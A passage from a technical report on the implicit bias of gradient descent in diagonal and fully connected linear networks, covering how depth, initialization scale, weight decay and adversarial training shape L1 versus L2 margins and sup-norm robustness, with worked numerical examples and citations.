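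Moroshko and colleagues simulated depth-2 networks on data sets of three points in three dimensions. When the minimum-L1 classifier was unique and had the same support vectors as the Euclidean one, training moved toward it whether α was small or large. When several classifiers tied for the smallest L1 norm, α affected which of them training reached.

Tsilivis and colleagues compared the models on larger synthetic data sets. When the true classifier had about 4 nonzero weights and the inputs had about 512 nonzero coordinates, gradient descent on the depth-2 network had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy than gradient descent on plain weights. Coordinate descent on plain weights, which also favours a small L1 norm, did similarly well. When the true classifier was dense, the three methods generalized about equally. These runs used ordinary training and measured accuracy on clean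 data, so they confirm the preference for sparse weights but don't measure robustness. The same study also trained on perturbed data.

### Depth can overshoot

Depth 2 replaces the L2 norm with the L1 norm, which the sup-norm margin divides by. Adding more layers need not improve sup-norm robustness further, because the exponent 2/D then falls below 1 and the penalty is no longer the L1 norm. As D grows, the penalty approaches a count of the nonzero weights, regardless of their size.

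Take two training examples with signed inputs (1, 0, 0.4) and (0, 1, 0.4). Each has a strong coordinate of its own, and they share a weaker one. The weights below give both examples a signed output of 1.

| Penalty minimized | Weights | Sup-norm margin | L2 margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm (plain linear model) | (0.758, 0.758, 0.606) | 0.471 | 0.812 |
| L1 norm (depth 2) | (1, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.707 |
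| Sum of \|wⱼ\|^(2/3) (depth 3) | (0, 0, 2.5) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

At depth 3, the weights (1, 1, 0) have a penalty of 2, while (0, 0, 2.5) has a penalty of 2.5^(2/3) ≈ 1.84. The optimum therefore relies only on the shared coordinate, which an attacker can erase by moving it just 0.4. This optimum is less robust to sup-norm attacks than the Euclidean solution.

The damage can be much worse with more examples. Suppose that each of 100 examples has a 1 in its own coordinate and a small value c in one shared coordinate. The minimum-L1 classifier puts no weight on the shared coordinate when c is below 0.01, and its sup-norm margin is 0.01. At depth 4, the optimum uses only the shared coordinate even when c is 0.00012, which makes its margin 83 times smaller. With 101 coordinates, the Euclidean solution's margin is never more than about 5.5 times smaller than the minimum-L1 classifier's.

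These results describe the global optimum, which gradient flow may not find. For diagonal networks with separate layers, Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi (2020) prove in *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* that the loss goes to zero if, in every coordinate, the last layer starts closer to zero than the others. If the gradient with respect to w also converges in direction, the classifier converges to a stationary point of the 2/D problem. An earlier version of the paper claimed this convergence without the assumption on the gradient.

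Both (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 2.5) are stationary points at depth 3. The cost |w₃|^(2/3) rises infinitely steeply from zero, so a small third weight always costs more than it saves on the other two, and (1, 1, 0) is a local minimum. To see which one training reaches, note that at depth 3 duⱼ/dt = 3uⱼ²gⱼ, so 1/uⱼ falls at the rate 3gⱼ and

uⱼ = α/(1 − 3αGⱼ).

The weight diverges when Gⱼ reaches 1/(3α). The two examples contribute equally to G by symmetry, so G is proportional to (1, 1, 0.8). Its first two coordinates reach the threshold together when the third is at 80% of it, so the third weight never exceeds about 125α³. From equal starting values, training therefore converges to the direction (1, 1, 0), the minimum-L1 classifier, for every α.

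This outcome depends on the starting values being equal. If the parameters of the third coordinate start more than 25% above the others, that coordinate reaches its own, lower threshold first and training ends at (0, 0, 1). At depth 2, unequal positive starting values do not change the limit here, because they only multiply an exponential by a constant.

At depth 3, even equal starting values do not always lead to the minimum-L1 classifier. Take ten copies of an easy example with signed input (1, 0.5) and one hard example, (0.1, 0.5). The second coordinate alone gives the best sup-norm margin, 0.5, compared with 0.433 for the Euclidean solution. But while all the weights are tiny, every example counts equally in the gradient, so the ten easy ones make the first coordinate grow faster. With α = 0.01, the first weight reaches 1 when the second coordinate is only about 54% of the way to its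 threshold. The hard example's gradient is five times as large in the second coordinate as in the first, but the first has only 1% of the way left, so the second can gain at most another 5%. Training ends with all the weight on the first coordinate and a margin of 0.1. This is again a local minimum, whereas the global optimum of the depth-3 problem here is the robust classifier.

At depth 2 the accumulated force is not bounded in this way, and the hard example eventually dominates. Moroshko and colleagues observed the same kind of failure at depth 3 in one of their simulations, where runs from small α ended in a local minimum. Vardi and colleagues prove that depth-3 training can even end at a point that is not a local minimum. Their example has a single training point, (1, 1). Equal starting values lead to equal weights, although putting all the weight on one coordinate would reduce the parameter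 norm. This failure does not reduce robustness, since both classifiers have the best possible sup-norm margin of 1.

### Fully connected layers keep the Euclidean bias

Depth alone does not change the favoured norm. A fully connected linear network multiplies the input by a series of full matrices, f(x) = W_D ⋯ W₁x. Vardi notes that its training dynamics differ greatly from those of a plain linear model, but gradient flow on the exponential or logistic loss still leads to the Euclidean max-margin classifier at every depth. Gunasekar and colleagues proved this for gradient descent on the exponential loss, assuming that the loss goes to zero and that the parameters and gradients converge in direction. Ji and Telgarsky later proved it for gradient flow without the convergence assumptions, provided that the flow has already separated the data.

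The length of the parameters again explains the result. The L2 norm of w is at most the product of the layers' Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries). For a given product, the sum of the squared norms is smallest when all layers have the same norm. The squared length of the parameters that produce w is therefore at least D‖w‖₂^(2/D), and aligned rank-one layers with equal norms attain this bound. The bound increases with ‖w‖₂ at every depth, so the shortest parameters always produce the classifier with the smallest L2 norm.

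If we rotate the inputs, a fully connected first layer can absorb the rotation without changing its norm, so the penalty cannot depend on the choice of axes. A diagonal layer cannot absorb a rotation, and its penalty depends on the axes, as a sup-norm attack does. On the two examples in the table, a fully connected network of depth 3 would converge to the solution in the first row, which has a sup-norm margin of 0.471.

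The result holds for networks with a single output. Gunasekar and colleagues point out that with several outputs, two fully connected layers favour a small sum of singular values of the combined weight matrix, while a single layer favours a small sum of squared entries.

Linear convolutional networks with filters as wide as the input instead favour sparsity in the Fourier transform of w, with the same exponent 2/D. Yun and colleagues extend the analysis to any network that acts diagonally after a fixed change of coordinates, and suggest designing architectures that produce sparsity where it is wanted. Sup-norm robustness would require sparsity in the coordinates that the attacker perturbs.

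### Regression favours the L1 norm at every depth

With the squared loss the parameters stay finite, and the limit depends on where they start. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, determined this limit exactly for diagonal networks that start at α and fit the training targets without error. At depth 2, the formula for the weights gives it almost at once. Rearranged, it reads

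arcsinh(wⱼ/(2α²)) = 4Gⱼ,

and G is a combination of the training inputs. This is the optimality condition for minimizing the sum of α²q(wⱼ/α²) over all w that fit the data, where q is the function with q(0) = 0 and derivative arcsinh(z/2). For small z, q(z) is close to z²/4, and for large z it grows like |z| log|z|. Gradient flow therefore approaches the solution of least L2 norm as α goes to infinity and the solution of least L1 norm as α goes to zero.

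Woodworth and colleagues found the same two limits at every greater depth. This surprised them, because an explicit L2 penalty on the parameters, like the logistic loss, would favour a small sum of |wⱼ|^(2/D). The result also shows that gradient flow does not simply find the fitting parameters nearest to the starting point.

The depth-3 formula explains the L1 limit. When α is tiny but wⱼ must reach an ordinary size, 3αGⱼ must end very close to +1 or −1. For weights that stay near zero, it can lie anywhere between those values. These are again the L1 optimality conditions. In regression, every training example can contribute to the combination with either sign, but in classification only the support vectors can contribute, a requirement violated by the early contributions of the ten easy examples.

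Among all solutions that fit the data, the one in the L1 limit changes its predictions the least under the worst sup-norm attack. Woodworth and colleagues add that this solution needs far fewer examples than the least-L2 solution when the true weights are sparse. Ng found the same contrast for classification.

Unequal starting values matter from depth 3 on, as in classification. In *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that a deep diagonal network with infinitesimal starting values minimizes a weighted L1 norm, whose weights depend on the relative sizes of those values. They explain this by how long each feature takes to grow from almost nothing to an ordinary size. This time is a distance, set by the feature's starting values, divided by a speed, set by its correlation with the part of the target not yet fitted. The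 feature with the shortest time grows first, and the network adjusts the features it has already learned before the next one emerges.

In the model w = u³ − v³, the penalty cⱼ per unit of weight on coordinate j is inversely proportional to that coordinate's starting value. An L1 norm weighted by these penalties measures the effect of an attack that can move each coordinate j by up to εcⱼ. A depth-3 network in which one coordinate starts at twice the value of the others therefore favours robustness to attacks that can move this coordinate only half as far as the others. The 25% threshold in the classification example fits the same rule, since (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 2.5) have equal weighted norms at that threshold.

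### Other update rules

The L1 bias at depth 2 also depends on the use of gradient descent. Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2026), in *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow*, analyse diagonal networks under a family of update rules that runs from gradient descent to sign gradient descent, which they treat as a stand-in for Adam. They write each weight as a product of one parameter per layer. At depth 2, with w = pr in a single coordinate, gradient flow conserves p² − r². This is the earlier conservation of uv in another form, because u² − v² = (u + v)(u − v). Sign descent conserves |p| − |r| instead. If λ is the size of that difference, the weight moves at the speed

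|p| + |r| = √(4|w| + λ²).

Under sign descent, each weight grows at a rate proportional to √|w| instead of |w|. The rate doesn't depend on the feature's strength because the update uses only the sign of the gradient. On the training point with one strong and 10,000 weak coordinates, weights that start equal stay equal at any depth. The sup-norm margin is then 0.0101, the same as for sign descent on plain weights, while the margin for gradient descent on a depth-2 network tends toward 1.

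For general depth D, Jacobs and colleagues find that large weights grow at a rate that scales as |w|^(q(D − 1)/D), where q is 2 for gradient descent and 1 for sign descent. Growth is therefore proportional to |w| at depth 2 under gradient descent, but approaches this under sign descent only as the depth goes to infinity. The same exponent determines the effect of decoupled weight decay, which shrinks the parameters in a step separate from the gradient update, as in the optimizer AdamW. With balanced layers at depth 2, this decay acts like an L1 penalty under gradient descent and a penalty on the sum of |wⱼ|^(3/2) under sign descent.

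Sign descent has an advantage over gradient descent near zero, where a deep network with small starting weights barely moves. When one layer of a depth-3 network starts at zero and the others at 0.01, the constant in the lower bound on its speed is 10⁻⁸ for gradient flow and 10⁻⁴ for sign flow.

These results describe the path of training but do not identify the final classifier. Existing margin theorems for sign descent suggest that training favours the weights with the smallest sup-norm, whatever the depth. Jacobs and colleagues argue that such theorems miss part of the geometry. In their simulations with Adam on 80 examples, deeper networks were better at recovering a sparse true classifier. Their term "L∞-margin" refers to the norm of the weights and corresponds to the L1 margin in this report.

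## Initialization scale and training time in diagonal networks

If a depth-2 diagonal network starts with every parameter equal to some α > 0 and trains indefinitely on separable data, it converges to a classifier of least L1 norm, whatever the value of α. In practice, training stops at a positive loss, when a network with a large α may still be close to the Euclidean max-margin classifier. Its robustness to sup-norm attacks therefore depends on both α and the final loss.

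### Why the order of limits matters

While every weight is far below 2α² in size, a depth-2 network follows the same path as a plain linear classifier, but 8α² times as fast, and moves toward the Euclidean solution. Researchers call this the kernel regime because the network acts like a linear model on fixed features (the derivatives of its output with respect to the parameters at initialization). Once a weight is well above 2α² in size, it grows at a rate proportional to its size. This is the rich regime, in which the features change and the L1 bias appears.

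Moroshko and colleagues trace the two outcomes to the order in which α and the training time go to infinity. If α goes to infinity first, with the training time held fixed, a theorem by Chizat, Oyallon and Bach keeps the network in the kernel regime, and longer training then leads to the Euclidean solution. If the training time goes to infinity first, the network reaches the L1 solution for every α. The order makes no difference for the squared loss, because the weights stay finite and a large enough α keeps the network in the kernel regime throughout training. Under the exponential loss, the weights grow without bound, so no fixed α keeps the network in that regime indefinitely.

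This happens roughly when A = log(1/L) is of order α², where L is the training loss. The signed outputs must reach about A to bring the loss down to L, so the weights grow in proportion to A and become comparable with 2α² when A is of order α². At depth D, A must be of order α^D.

### The theorems at the boundary

Moroshko and colleagues prove this estimate. They let α go to infinity and stop training at a loss that shrinks as α grows. If A grows more slowly than α^D, training yields the Euclidean max-margin classifier. The kernel regime therefore ends at a loss of exp(−cα^D), where c is a positive constant.

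At the boundary itself, suppose that α^D/A approaches a positive number μ. Under a condition on the support vectors, the classifier then minimizes

Q_μ(w) = q(w₁/μ) + … + q(w_d/μ), subject to a signed output of at least 1 on every example.

Woodworth and colleagues found the same penalty for regression, with α^D where μ appears here. It approaches the L2 bias for large μ and the L1 bias for small μ. The derivative of q is arcsinh(z/2) at depth 2 and the inverse of (1 − z)^(−D/(D−2)) − (1 + z)^(−D/(D−2)) at greater depths.

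The depth-2 case follows from the formula arcsinh(wⱼ/(2α²)) = 4Gⱼ, where Gⱼ is the accumulated force on weight j. Dividing w by its smallest signed output, which is close to A, gives weights ŵ that satisfy the constraints and turns the formula into arcsinh(ŵⱼ/(2μ)) = 4Gⱼ. If G is a non-negative combination of the support vectors alone, this equation and the constraints are the optimality conditions for minimizing Q_μ.

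The condition on the support vectors ensures that other examples contribute nothing to G in the limit. It requires the signed output of every example that is not a support vector of the final classifier to exceed the smallest signed output by at least some fixed percentage, from a point still inside the kernel regime until training stops. The outputs are by then so large that a gap of even a few percent makes such an example's share of the gradient negligible. An example that stops being a support vector during this period leaves a lasting contribution in G, which violates the optimality conditions.

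When A grows faster than α^D and the condition still holds, training reaches the minimum-L1 classifier at every depth. From depth 3 on, this can conflict with the bias of endless training toward a small sum of |wⱼ|^(2/D). Moroshko and colleagues conclude that the condition must fail whenever the minimum-L1 classifier is not a stationary point of that sum. They also show that a plain linear model meets the condition on almost every data set, so a failure indicates that the network has left the kernel regime. Their theorems do not determine which classifier training reaches when the condition fails.

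### One strong coordinate and 10,000 weak ones

The training point with one coordinate of 1 and 10,000 coordinates of 0.01 makes these limits concrete. With a single example, the support vector cannot change, and the formulas are exact for every α. At depth 2 the weights are

wⱼ = 2α² sinh(4xⱼs),

where s is the loss accumulated over training time. The signed output is therefore 2α²(sinh 4s + 100 sinh 0.04s), and the L1 norm is 2α²(sinh 4s + 10,000 sinh 0.04s). The sup-norm margin is the ratio of the two, so α cancels and the margin depends only on s. Because the output equals A, s in turn depends only on A/α², which is 1/μ.

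| α | μ at a loss of e⁻¹⁰ | Sup-norm margin at a loss of e⁻¹⁰ | Loss at which the margin reaches 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.0198 | 10^(−62,500) |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.026 | 10^(−625) |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.42 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.98 | 0.87 |

When all four networks have reached a loss of e⁻¹⁰ (about 0.00005) on the training point, the margin for α = 10 matches the Euclidean solution's 0.0198, but the margin for α = 0.01 is almost 50 times as large. With α = 0.01, the margin passes half its maximum when the loss has fallen only from 1 to 0.87, so most of the change in direction happens while the weights are still too small to reduce the loss much.

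A network with α = 1 also needs A/α² = 100,000 to match the margin of 0.98, so its loss must fall to e^(−100,000), or about 10^(−43,000). Since the loss falls roughly like 1/t, the training time would be about 10^(43,000).

### Simulations with three training points

Moroshko and colleagues found similar numbers in their three-dimensional simulations, where they divided each gradient by the loss to speed up training. They used one dataset whose Euclidean and minimum-L1 classifiers differ but have the same support vectors. As predicted, depth-2 runs on this dataset with α = 100 and α = 10,000 started toward the average of the signed inputs, went to the Euclidean solution, and then moved along the minimizers of Q_μ to the minimum-L1 classifier. With smaller α, the runs headed more directly for the minimum-L1 classifier, without passing through the Euclidean one.

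The solution first departed visibly from the Euclidean one at about μ = 0.5. For α = 100, this corresponds to a loss of exp(−10,000/0.5), or about 10^(−8,700). The solution came close to the L1 limit only at μ = 0.001, which corresponds to a loss of about 10^(−434) for α = 1 and about 10^(−4,000,000) for α = 100. Ordinary training in double precision could not reach any of these losses, because the computer rounds positive numbers below about 10^(−324) to zero.

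The requirement is stricter in high dimension. With three coordinates, μ = 0.001 was close enough to the limit, but in the table above it gives only 42% of the largest sup-norm margin. Each of the 10,000 weak weights is tiny by then, but their sum still exceeds the strong weight.

On another three-point set, the two solutions have different support vectors, and the stability condition fails once μ drops below about 0.04. The path of Q_μ minimizers has a kink there, and the training runs left the path near the kink, though runs with larger α followed it somewhat longer. It is an open question whether training with a sufficiently large α would follow the path all the way. In depth-3 simulations from large α, training passed the Euclidean solution, stayed near the Q_μ path for a while, and then turned toward the minimizer of the sum of |wⱼ|^(2/3).

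### Why depth speeds up the approach to the L1 solution

Moroshko and colleagues compared depths 2, 3 and 10 on the set with unchanged support vectors, using the same starting scale α^D. Deeper networks came close to the minimum-L1 classifier at much larger losses than shallower ones did. At each depth, the value of A needed to bring the L1 norm within 5% of its minimum was proportional to α^D, even for small α, where the theorems do not apply.

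The reason is how a weight responds to accumulated force. If a single training point has coordinates 1 and 0.9, the weaker coordinate always has 90% of the stronger one's accumulated force. At depth 2, weights grow exponentially in this force, so the weaker one is only modestly behind. At depth 3, the stronger weight diverges when its force reaches 1/(3α). The weaker coordinate's force is then 90% of that threshold, so its weight is at most 1,000α³. The table gives the weaker weight when the stronger one reaches 1.

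| Starting scale α^D | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.40 | 0.035 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.25 | 0.0008 |

Matt and Stöger (2025), in *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks*, prove the general version for regression, assuming that the solution with the smallest L1 norm is unique. (Their α is α^D in the notation here.) At depth 3 or more, the L1 distance between the trained weights and that solution shrinks in proportion to α^D. At depth 2 it shrinks like (α²)^(1−ρ), where ρ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the data. A change to the weights that leaves all training predictions the same may reduce the L1 norm on the coordinates where that solution is nonzero, but it must add some on the others. ρ is the largest possible reduction per unit added.

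For the point (1, 0.9), ρ is 0.9, so cutting the error tenfold requires reducing α² by a factor of 10¹⁰. For the point with 10,000 weak coordinates, ρ is only 0.01, and depth helps less. A depth-3 network with α = 1 still needs a loss of about 10^(−11,000) to reach a margin of 0.98.

Woodworth and colleagues had shown that a polynomially small α is enough at depth 3 or more, but their guarantee for depth 2 required an exponentially small α. Under the newer rates, the depth-2 guarantee is pessimistic for a fixed data set unless ρ is close to 1. In Matt and Stöger's experiments with noisy targets, ρ was very close to 1, and deeper networks had a clear advantage.

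The rates should carry over to classification as long as the support vectors do not change, because the minimizer of Q_μ is then also the regression solution that starts from scale μ and gives each support vector an output of 1. Cutting the error tenfold would require making A 10 times as large at depth 3 or more, and 10^(1/(1−ρ)) times as large at depth 2.

The coordinates whose weights fade most slowly reduce robustness only slightly, though. For a single point with positive coordinates and a classifier with positive weights, the sup-norm margin is the average of the coordinates, weighted by the classifier's weights. With weights of 1 and 0.40 on the point (1, 0.9), the margin is 0.97, and the maximum is 1.

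### The cost of starting close to zero

A tiny α slows training because the network starts near a saddle point, where every parameter is zero and all gradients vanish. Suppose the leading coordinate of a single training point is 1. The accumulated force needed to bring its weight from zero to 1 is about log(1/α)/2 at depth 2 and 1/(D(D − 2)α^(D−2)) at greater depths. With α = 0.01, this is 2.3 at depth 2, 33 at depth 3 and 1,250 at depth 4. Since the force starts at 1 and falls with the loss, training takes at least that long. The gap between depths is smaller when the networks have the same starting scale α^D. At α^D = 10⁻⁴, the three values are 2.3, 6.8 and 12.

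The delay continues after the network leaves the saddle. Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2025), in *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks*, analyse depth-2 regression with random inputs as the numbers of examples and coordinates grow in proportion. With small α, the loss stays on a plateau and then falls over a time of order log(1/α), as the network learns the true weights one after another. With unlimited data, it learns a true weight of 1 in about half the time it takes to learn a true weight of 0.5.

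When there are fewer examples than coordinates, the loss eventually falls exponentially, but more slowly for smaller α. A smaller α therefore slows convergence even late in training, though it gives a solution closer to the least L1 norm. The derivation uses non-rigorous methods from statistical physics, but its predictions closely matched simulations in 500 dimensions. On gene-expression data, the measured rates differed from the predicted ones, but convergence was again slower with smaller α.

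Stopping training early can do more harm when the bias favours sparse weights. In *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026) study regression with explicit penalties. They find that, close to an exact fit, a small reduction in training error can bring a much larger reduction in the error of the weights. This gain is larger under an L1 penalty than an L2 penalty, and larger for sparser targets. Their experiments with depth-2 diagonal networks showed the same ordering.

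### Weight decay as a shortcut

An explicit penalty on the parameters can take a network out of the kernel regime without extreme losses. Add (λ/2)(‖u‖₂² + ‖v‖₂²) to the loss. Every parameter then shrinks at rate λ in addition to its usual motion, and the depth-2 weights become

wⱼ = 2α²e^(−2λt) sinh(4Gⱼ).

Weight decay in effect shrinks the starting scale from α to αe^(−λt). For the earlier point with 10,000 weak coordinates, with α = 1 and λ = 0.001, the effective scale falls to 0.01 after a time of about 4,600. By then the loss has levelled off near 0.0005, where its gradient balances the penalty's, and the sup-norm margin is about 0.97. Without weight decay, reaching that margin requires a loss with tens of thousands of zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit.

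*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) proves that this change is abrupt in classification when α is large and λ is small. Until shortly before the time (log α)/λ, a depth-2 diagonal network points in the direction of the Euclidean max-margin classifier. At some moment shortly after that time, the parameters are close to a KKT point of the least-norm problem. The global solution of this problem is the minimum-L1 classifier, but the theorem does not guarantee that the network reaches it. Nishiyama and Imaizumi find the corresponding transition in regression, at 2(log α)/λ in their units, followed by convergence to the L1-penalized solution.

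Lyu and colleagues tested the prediction on 256 examples with 100,000 coordinates of ±1, only three of which determined the label. The network soon fitted the training data but did poorly on new points. Much later, its test accuracy rose sharply to 100%, a delayed improvement known as grokking. Although each parameter started at only about 0.29, the weights can stay below 2α² for a long time because a classifier that spreads its output over 100,000 coordinates needs only tiny weights.

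### Uneven starting values and wide layers

The results so far assume that all parameters start at the same value. Woodworth and colleagues showed that, for regression at depth 2, unequal starting values change the L2 end of the range, where the penalty on wⱼ² becomes inversely proportional to the square of coordinate j's starting value. The L1 limit stays the same at this depth.

The weighted L1 norm that Zhao and colleagues derived for deeper networks with infinitesimal starting values, also in regression, can penalize positive and negative weights differently. Consider a depth-3 network in which each weight is a product abc, and let the three factors start in the ratio √2 : √2 : 1, all positive. The distance a weight must travel to become large and positive is then

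∫₁^∞ dx/(x² + 1) = π/4,

while the distance to a large negative value is 3π/4. The network therefore minimizes the sum of its positive weights plus three times the total size of its negative ones. This sum measures the largest upward change in a prediction when an attacker can raise each coordinate by ε or lower it by 3ε. An ordinary sup-norm attack has no such asymmetry, so the solution need not be the most robust one against it. The model u³ − v³ with equal starting values treats both signs alike.

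Increasing a network's width can also move it into the kernel regime. Woodworth and colleagues consider regression with k hidden units per input coordinate. The units' incoming and outgoing weights start as independent Gaussians with standard deviation α. As k grows, with the initial weights of the overall linear model going to zero, the network acts like a depth-2 diagonal network with starting scale α√(k/2). With α = 0.03 and k = 1,000, that scale is about 0.67. A wide network can therefore keep much of the L2 bias even when its parameters and initial outputs are small.

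### From the L1 norm to robustness

Of these studies of diagonal networks, only Tsilivis and colleagues measured accuracy under sup-norm attack, and they did so after training on perturbed examples. The others report norms, directions, training loss or error on clean data, and they relate to robustness through the L1 norm.

In classification, the L1 norm exactly determines the sup-norm margin on the training set when the smallest signed output is 1, because the margin is then 1/‖w‖₁. A network in Moroshko and colleagues' simulations whose L1 norm is within 5% of the minimum therefore has at least 95% of the largest possible sup-norm margin. Regression has no decision boundary, but ε‖w‖₁ is the largest change that a sup-norm attack of size ε can cause in a prediction.

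Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Closed-form ℓ_r norm scaling with data for overparameterized linear regression*, studied how the L1 norm of the solution that fits the data with the least Lp norm (1 < p ≤ 2) changes as the number of examples n and the number of coordinates grow in proportion. Once the signal dominates, the L1 norm levels off if p is below 1.5. For larger p it keeps growing like n^(1 − 1/(2(p−1))), which is √n for p = 2. They then matched each starting scale α of a depth-2 diagonal network to an effective p, and the trained networks followed the same pattern. A small enough α should therefore keep the effect of a sup-norm attack on regression predictions from growing as data are added.

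A classifier that fits the training set with a small L1 norm may be neither robust nor accurate on new points. Lyu and colleagues also constructed a task that suits the Euclidean bias. They separated two Gaussian classes by a wide gap along a random direction, which generally involves every coordinate. They then trained a depth-2 network with weight decay on 32 examples. The network reached 100% test accuracy early in training. After the L1 bias took over, test accuracy fell to nearly 50%, even though training was favouring a larger sup-norm margin on those 32 examples.

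## What remains of the Euclidean bias under adversarial training

Adversarial training minimizes the loss on the worst perturbation of each training point within a chosen radius ε. For sup-norm perturbations, this loss depends on the L1 norm of the weights, but on separable data gradient descent generally finds a compromise between the minimum-L1 classifier and the Euclidean max-margin classifier. If ε is small, this compromise can be almost as vulnerable to sup-norm perturbations as the classifier found by ordinary training.

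### The smallest L2 norm among robust classifiers

A sup-norm attack of size ε lowers every signed output w·sᵢ by ε‖w‖₁. With the exponential loss, adversarial training therefore minimizes

L(w) = exp(−w·s₁ + ε‖w‖₁) + … + exp(−w·sₙ + ε‖w‖₁).

Call w·sᵢ − ε‖w‖₁ the worst-case output on example i, and let ε* be the largest sup-norm margin of any linear classifier on the data. As long as ε is below ε*, some w makes every worst-case output positive, and the loss again has no minimum. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* that gradient descent then converges in direction to the solution of

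minimize ‖w‖₂ subject to w·sᵢ − ε‖w‖₁ ≥ 1 for every i.

This is the hard-margin support vector machine with each training point replaced by the whole cube of its perturbations. Tsilivis and colleagues extended the result to steepest descent in any Lp norm, with infinitely small steps. That norm then replaces the L2 norm in the objective.

Their proof is short for gradient flow. Among weights of L2 length 1, let u be the one whose smallest worst-case output across the examples is largest, and call that output γ_ε. Under any allowed attack, including the worst one for the current w, u gives every example an output of at least γ_ε. The negative gradient therefore has a component of at least γ_ε L along u, so log(1/L) rises by at least γ_ε for each unit of distance that w travels. Every worst-case output is at least log(1/L), so the smallest one, divided by the length of w, must approach its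 maximum, γ_ε.

### A mixture of two norms

The definition of γ_ε also shows which norm this training favours. For every w, the smallest signed output is at most γ_ε‖w‖₂ + ε‖w‖₁, with equality for the trained direction. The trained classifier therefore also solves

minimize γ_ε‖w‖₂ + ε‖w‖₁ subject to w·sᵢ ≥ 1 for every i.

Li and colleagues derived this mixed-norm form from the optimality conditions but did not give the coefficients explicitly. The classifier withstands any sup-norm perturbation of size ε followed by any L2 perturbation of size up to γ_ε, and no other linear classifier withstands a larger L2 perturbation after the first.

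As ε grows, γ_ε shrinks, so the L1 norm gets more weight. Raising ε therefore never lowers the sup-norm margin on the training set and never raises the L2 margin.

If the optimizer and the attack both favour classifiers that are small in the same norm, adversarial training does not change which classifier training converges to. Coordinate descent maximizes the smallest signed output divided by ‖w‖₁. A sup-norm attack of size ε lowers this ratio by exactly ε for every classifier, so their ranking stays the same and coordinate descent still finds a minimum-L1 classifier. Gradient descent under L2 attacks likewise still finds the Euclidean max-margin classifier. For depth-2 diagonal networks under sup-norm attacks, Tsilivis and colleagues show that the parameters with the smallest Euclidean norm again give the minimum-L1 classifier. They prove convergence only to a KKT point, but expect that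 the methods of Moroshko and colleagues would show that training reaches the optimum.

### One strong coordinate and 10,000 weak ones

The training point x from before has one coordinate of 1 and 10,000 coordinates of 0.01. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* proves that the solution for a single training point is that point soft-thresholded at ε, as the class means were earlier.

For ε = 0.005, the strong weight is 0.995 and each weak weight is 0.005. The output on x is 0.995 + 0.5 = 1.495 and the L1 norm is 0.995 + 50 = 50.995, so the sup-norm margin is 0.029.

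| Attack size ε in training | Strong weight | Each weak weight | Sup-norm margin | L2 margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.020 | 1.41 |
| 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.029 | 1.34 |
| 0.009 | 0.991 | 0.001 | 0.099 | 1.10 |
| 0.0099 | 0.9901 | 0.0001 | 0.50 | 1.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Halving the weak weights barely increases the margin, because 10,000 of them still dominate the L1 norm. At ε = 0.01 the weak weights become zero, and the margin reaches its maximum of 1. The classifier from ordinary training already withstands attacks of up to 0.0198, which covers every attack in the table. Adversarial training still changes the weights because the loss depends on the size of the worst-case outputs, even when all of them are positive.

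With several training points, the optimality conditions give the same form. The classifier's weights are proportional to a weighted average of the signed inputs, soft-thresholded at ε, with the average weighted to make the thresholded vector as short as possible. In the earlier data set with one signal coordinate, 10,000 noise coordinates and 100 examples, the examples are weighted roughly equally when ε is small. Training at ε = 0.02 should therefore work about as well as thresholding the plain average, which raised the attack size needed to halve accuracy from 0.012 to about 0.37.

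An attack of 1% or 2% of ε* is enough in these examples only because the weak coordinates are so weak. In general, training at ε guarantees only a sup-norm margin above ε. So if ε is a quarter of ε*, the trained classifier has more than a quarter of the best margin in any dimension, but possibly not much more. For example, if the 10,000 weak coordinates are 0.26 instead of 0.01, the best margin is still 1, but ordinary training gives a sup-norm margin of 0.260 and adversarial training at ε = 0.25 gives 0.266.

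### The largest feasible attack

The choice of norm stops mattering as ε approaches ε*. A classifier keeps every worst-case output non-negative exactly when its sup-norm margin is at least ε. At ε = ε*, only the minimum-L1 classifiers do this, so procedures that favour a small L2 norm and those that favour a small L1 norm choose from the same classifiers. Tsilivis and colleagues explain that once each training point is expanded into a cube of size ε*, the decision boundary of any classifier that still separates the cubes touches one of them, so the remaining margin is zero in every norm.

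If several classifiers tie for the smallest L1 norm, the procedures can still differ, because gradient descent approaches the one with the smallest L2 norm as ε rises toward ε*.

Above ε*, no classifier fits all the perturbed points. Li and colleagues show that the adversarial loss then has a unique finite minimizer, which also minimizes the ordinary loss plus some multiple of ‖w‖₁. The solution therefore no longer depends on the training procedure, as long as the procedure finds the minimum.

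Regression has such a minimum at every ε, and there the Euclidean bias disappears much sooner. Under a sup-norm attack, the squared error on an example becomes

(|yᵢ − w·xᵢ| + ε‖w‖₁)².

Among weights that fit the data exactly, those with the smallest L1 norm have the lowest adversarial loss. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that when linear regression has more parameters than examples, adversarial training gives the minimum-norm solution that fits the data exactly, for every ε below some threshold. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) had already reported this, and contrasted it with explicit L1 and L2 penalties, which reach the corresponding solutions only as the penalty goes to zero. If the point with weak coordinates of 0.01 has a target of 1, adversarial training with any ε between 0 and 1 puts all the weight on the strong coordinate. In classification, the same point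 requires ε ≥ 0.01 for this to happen.

### How long the limit takes

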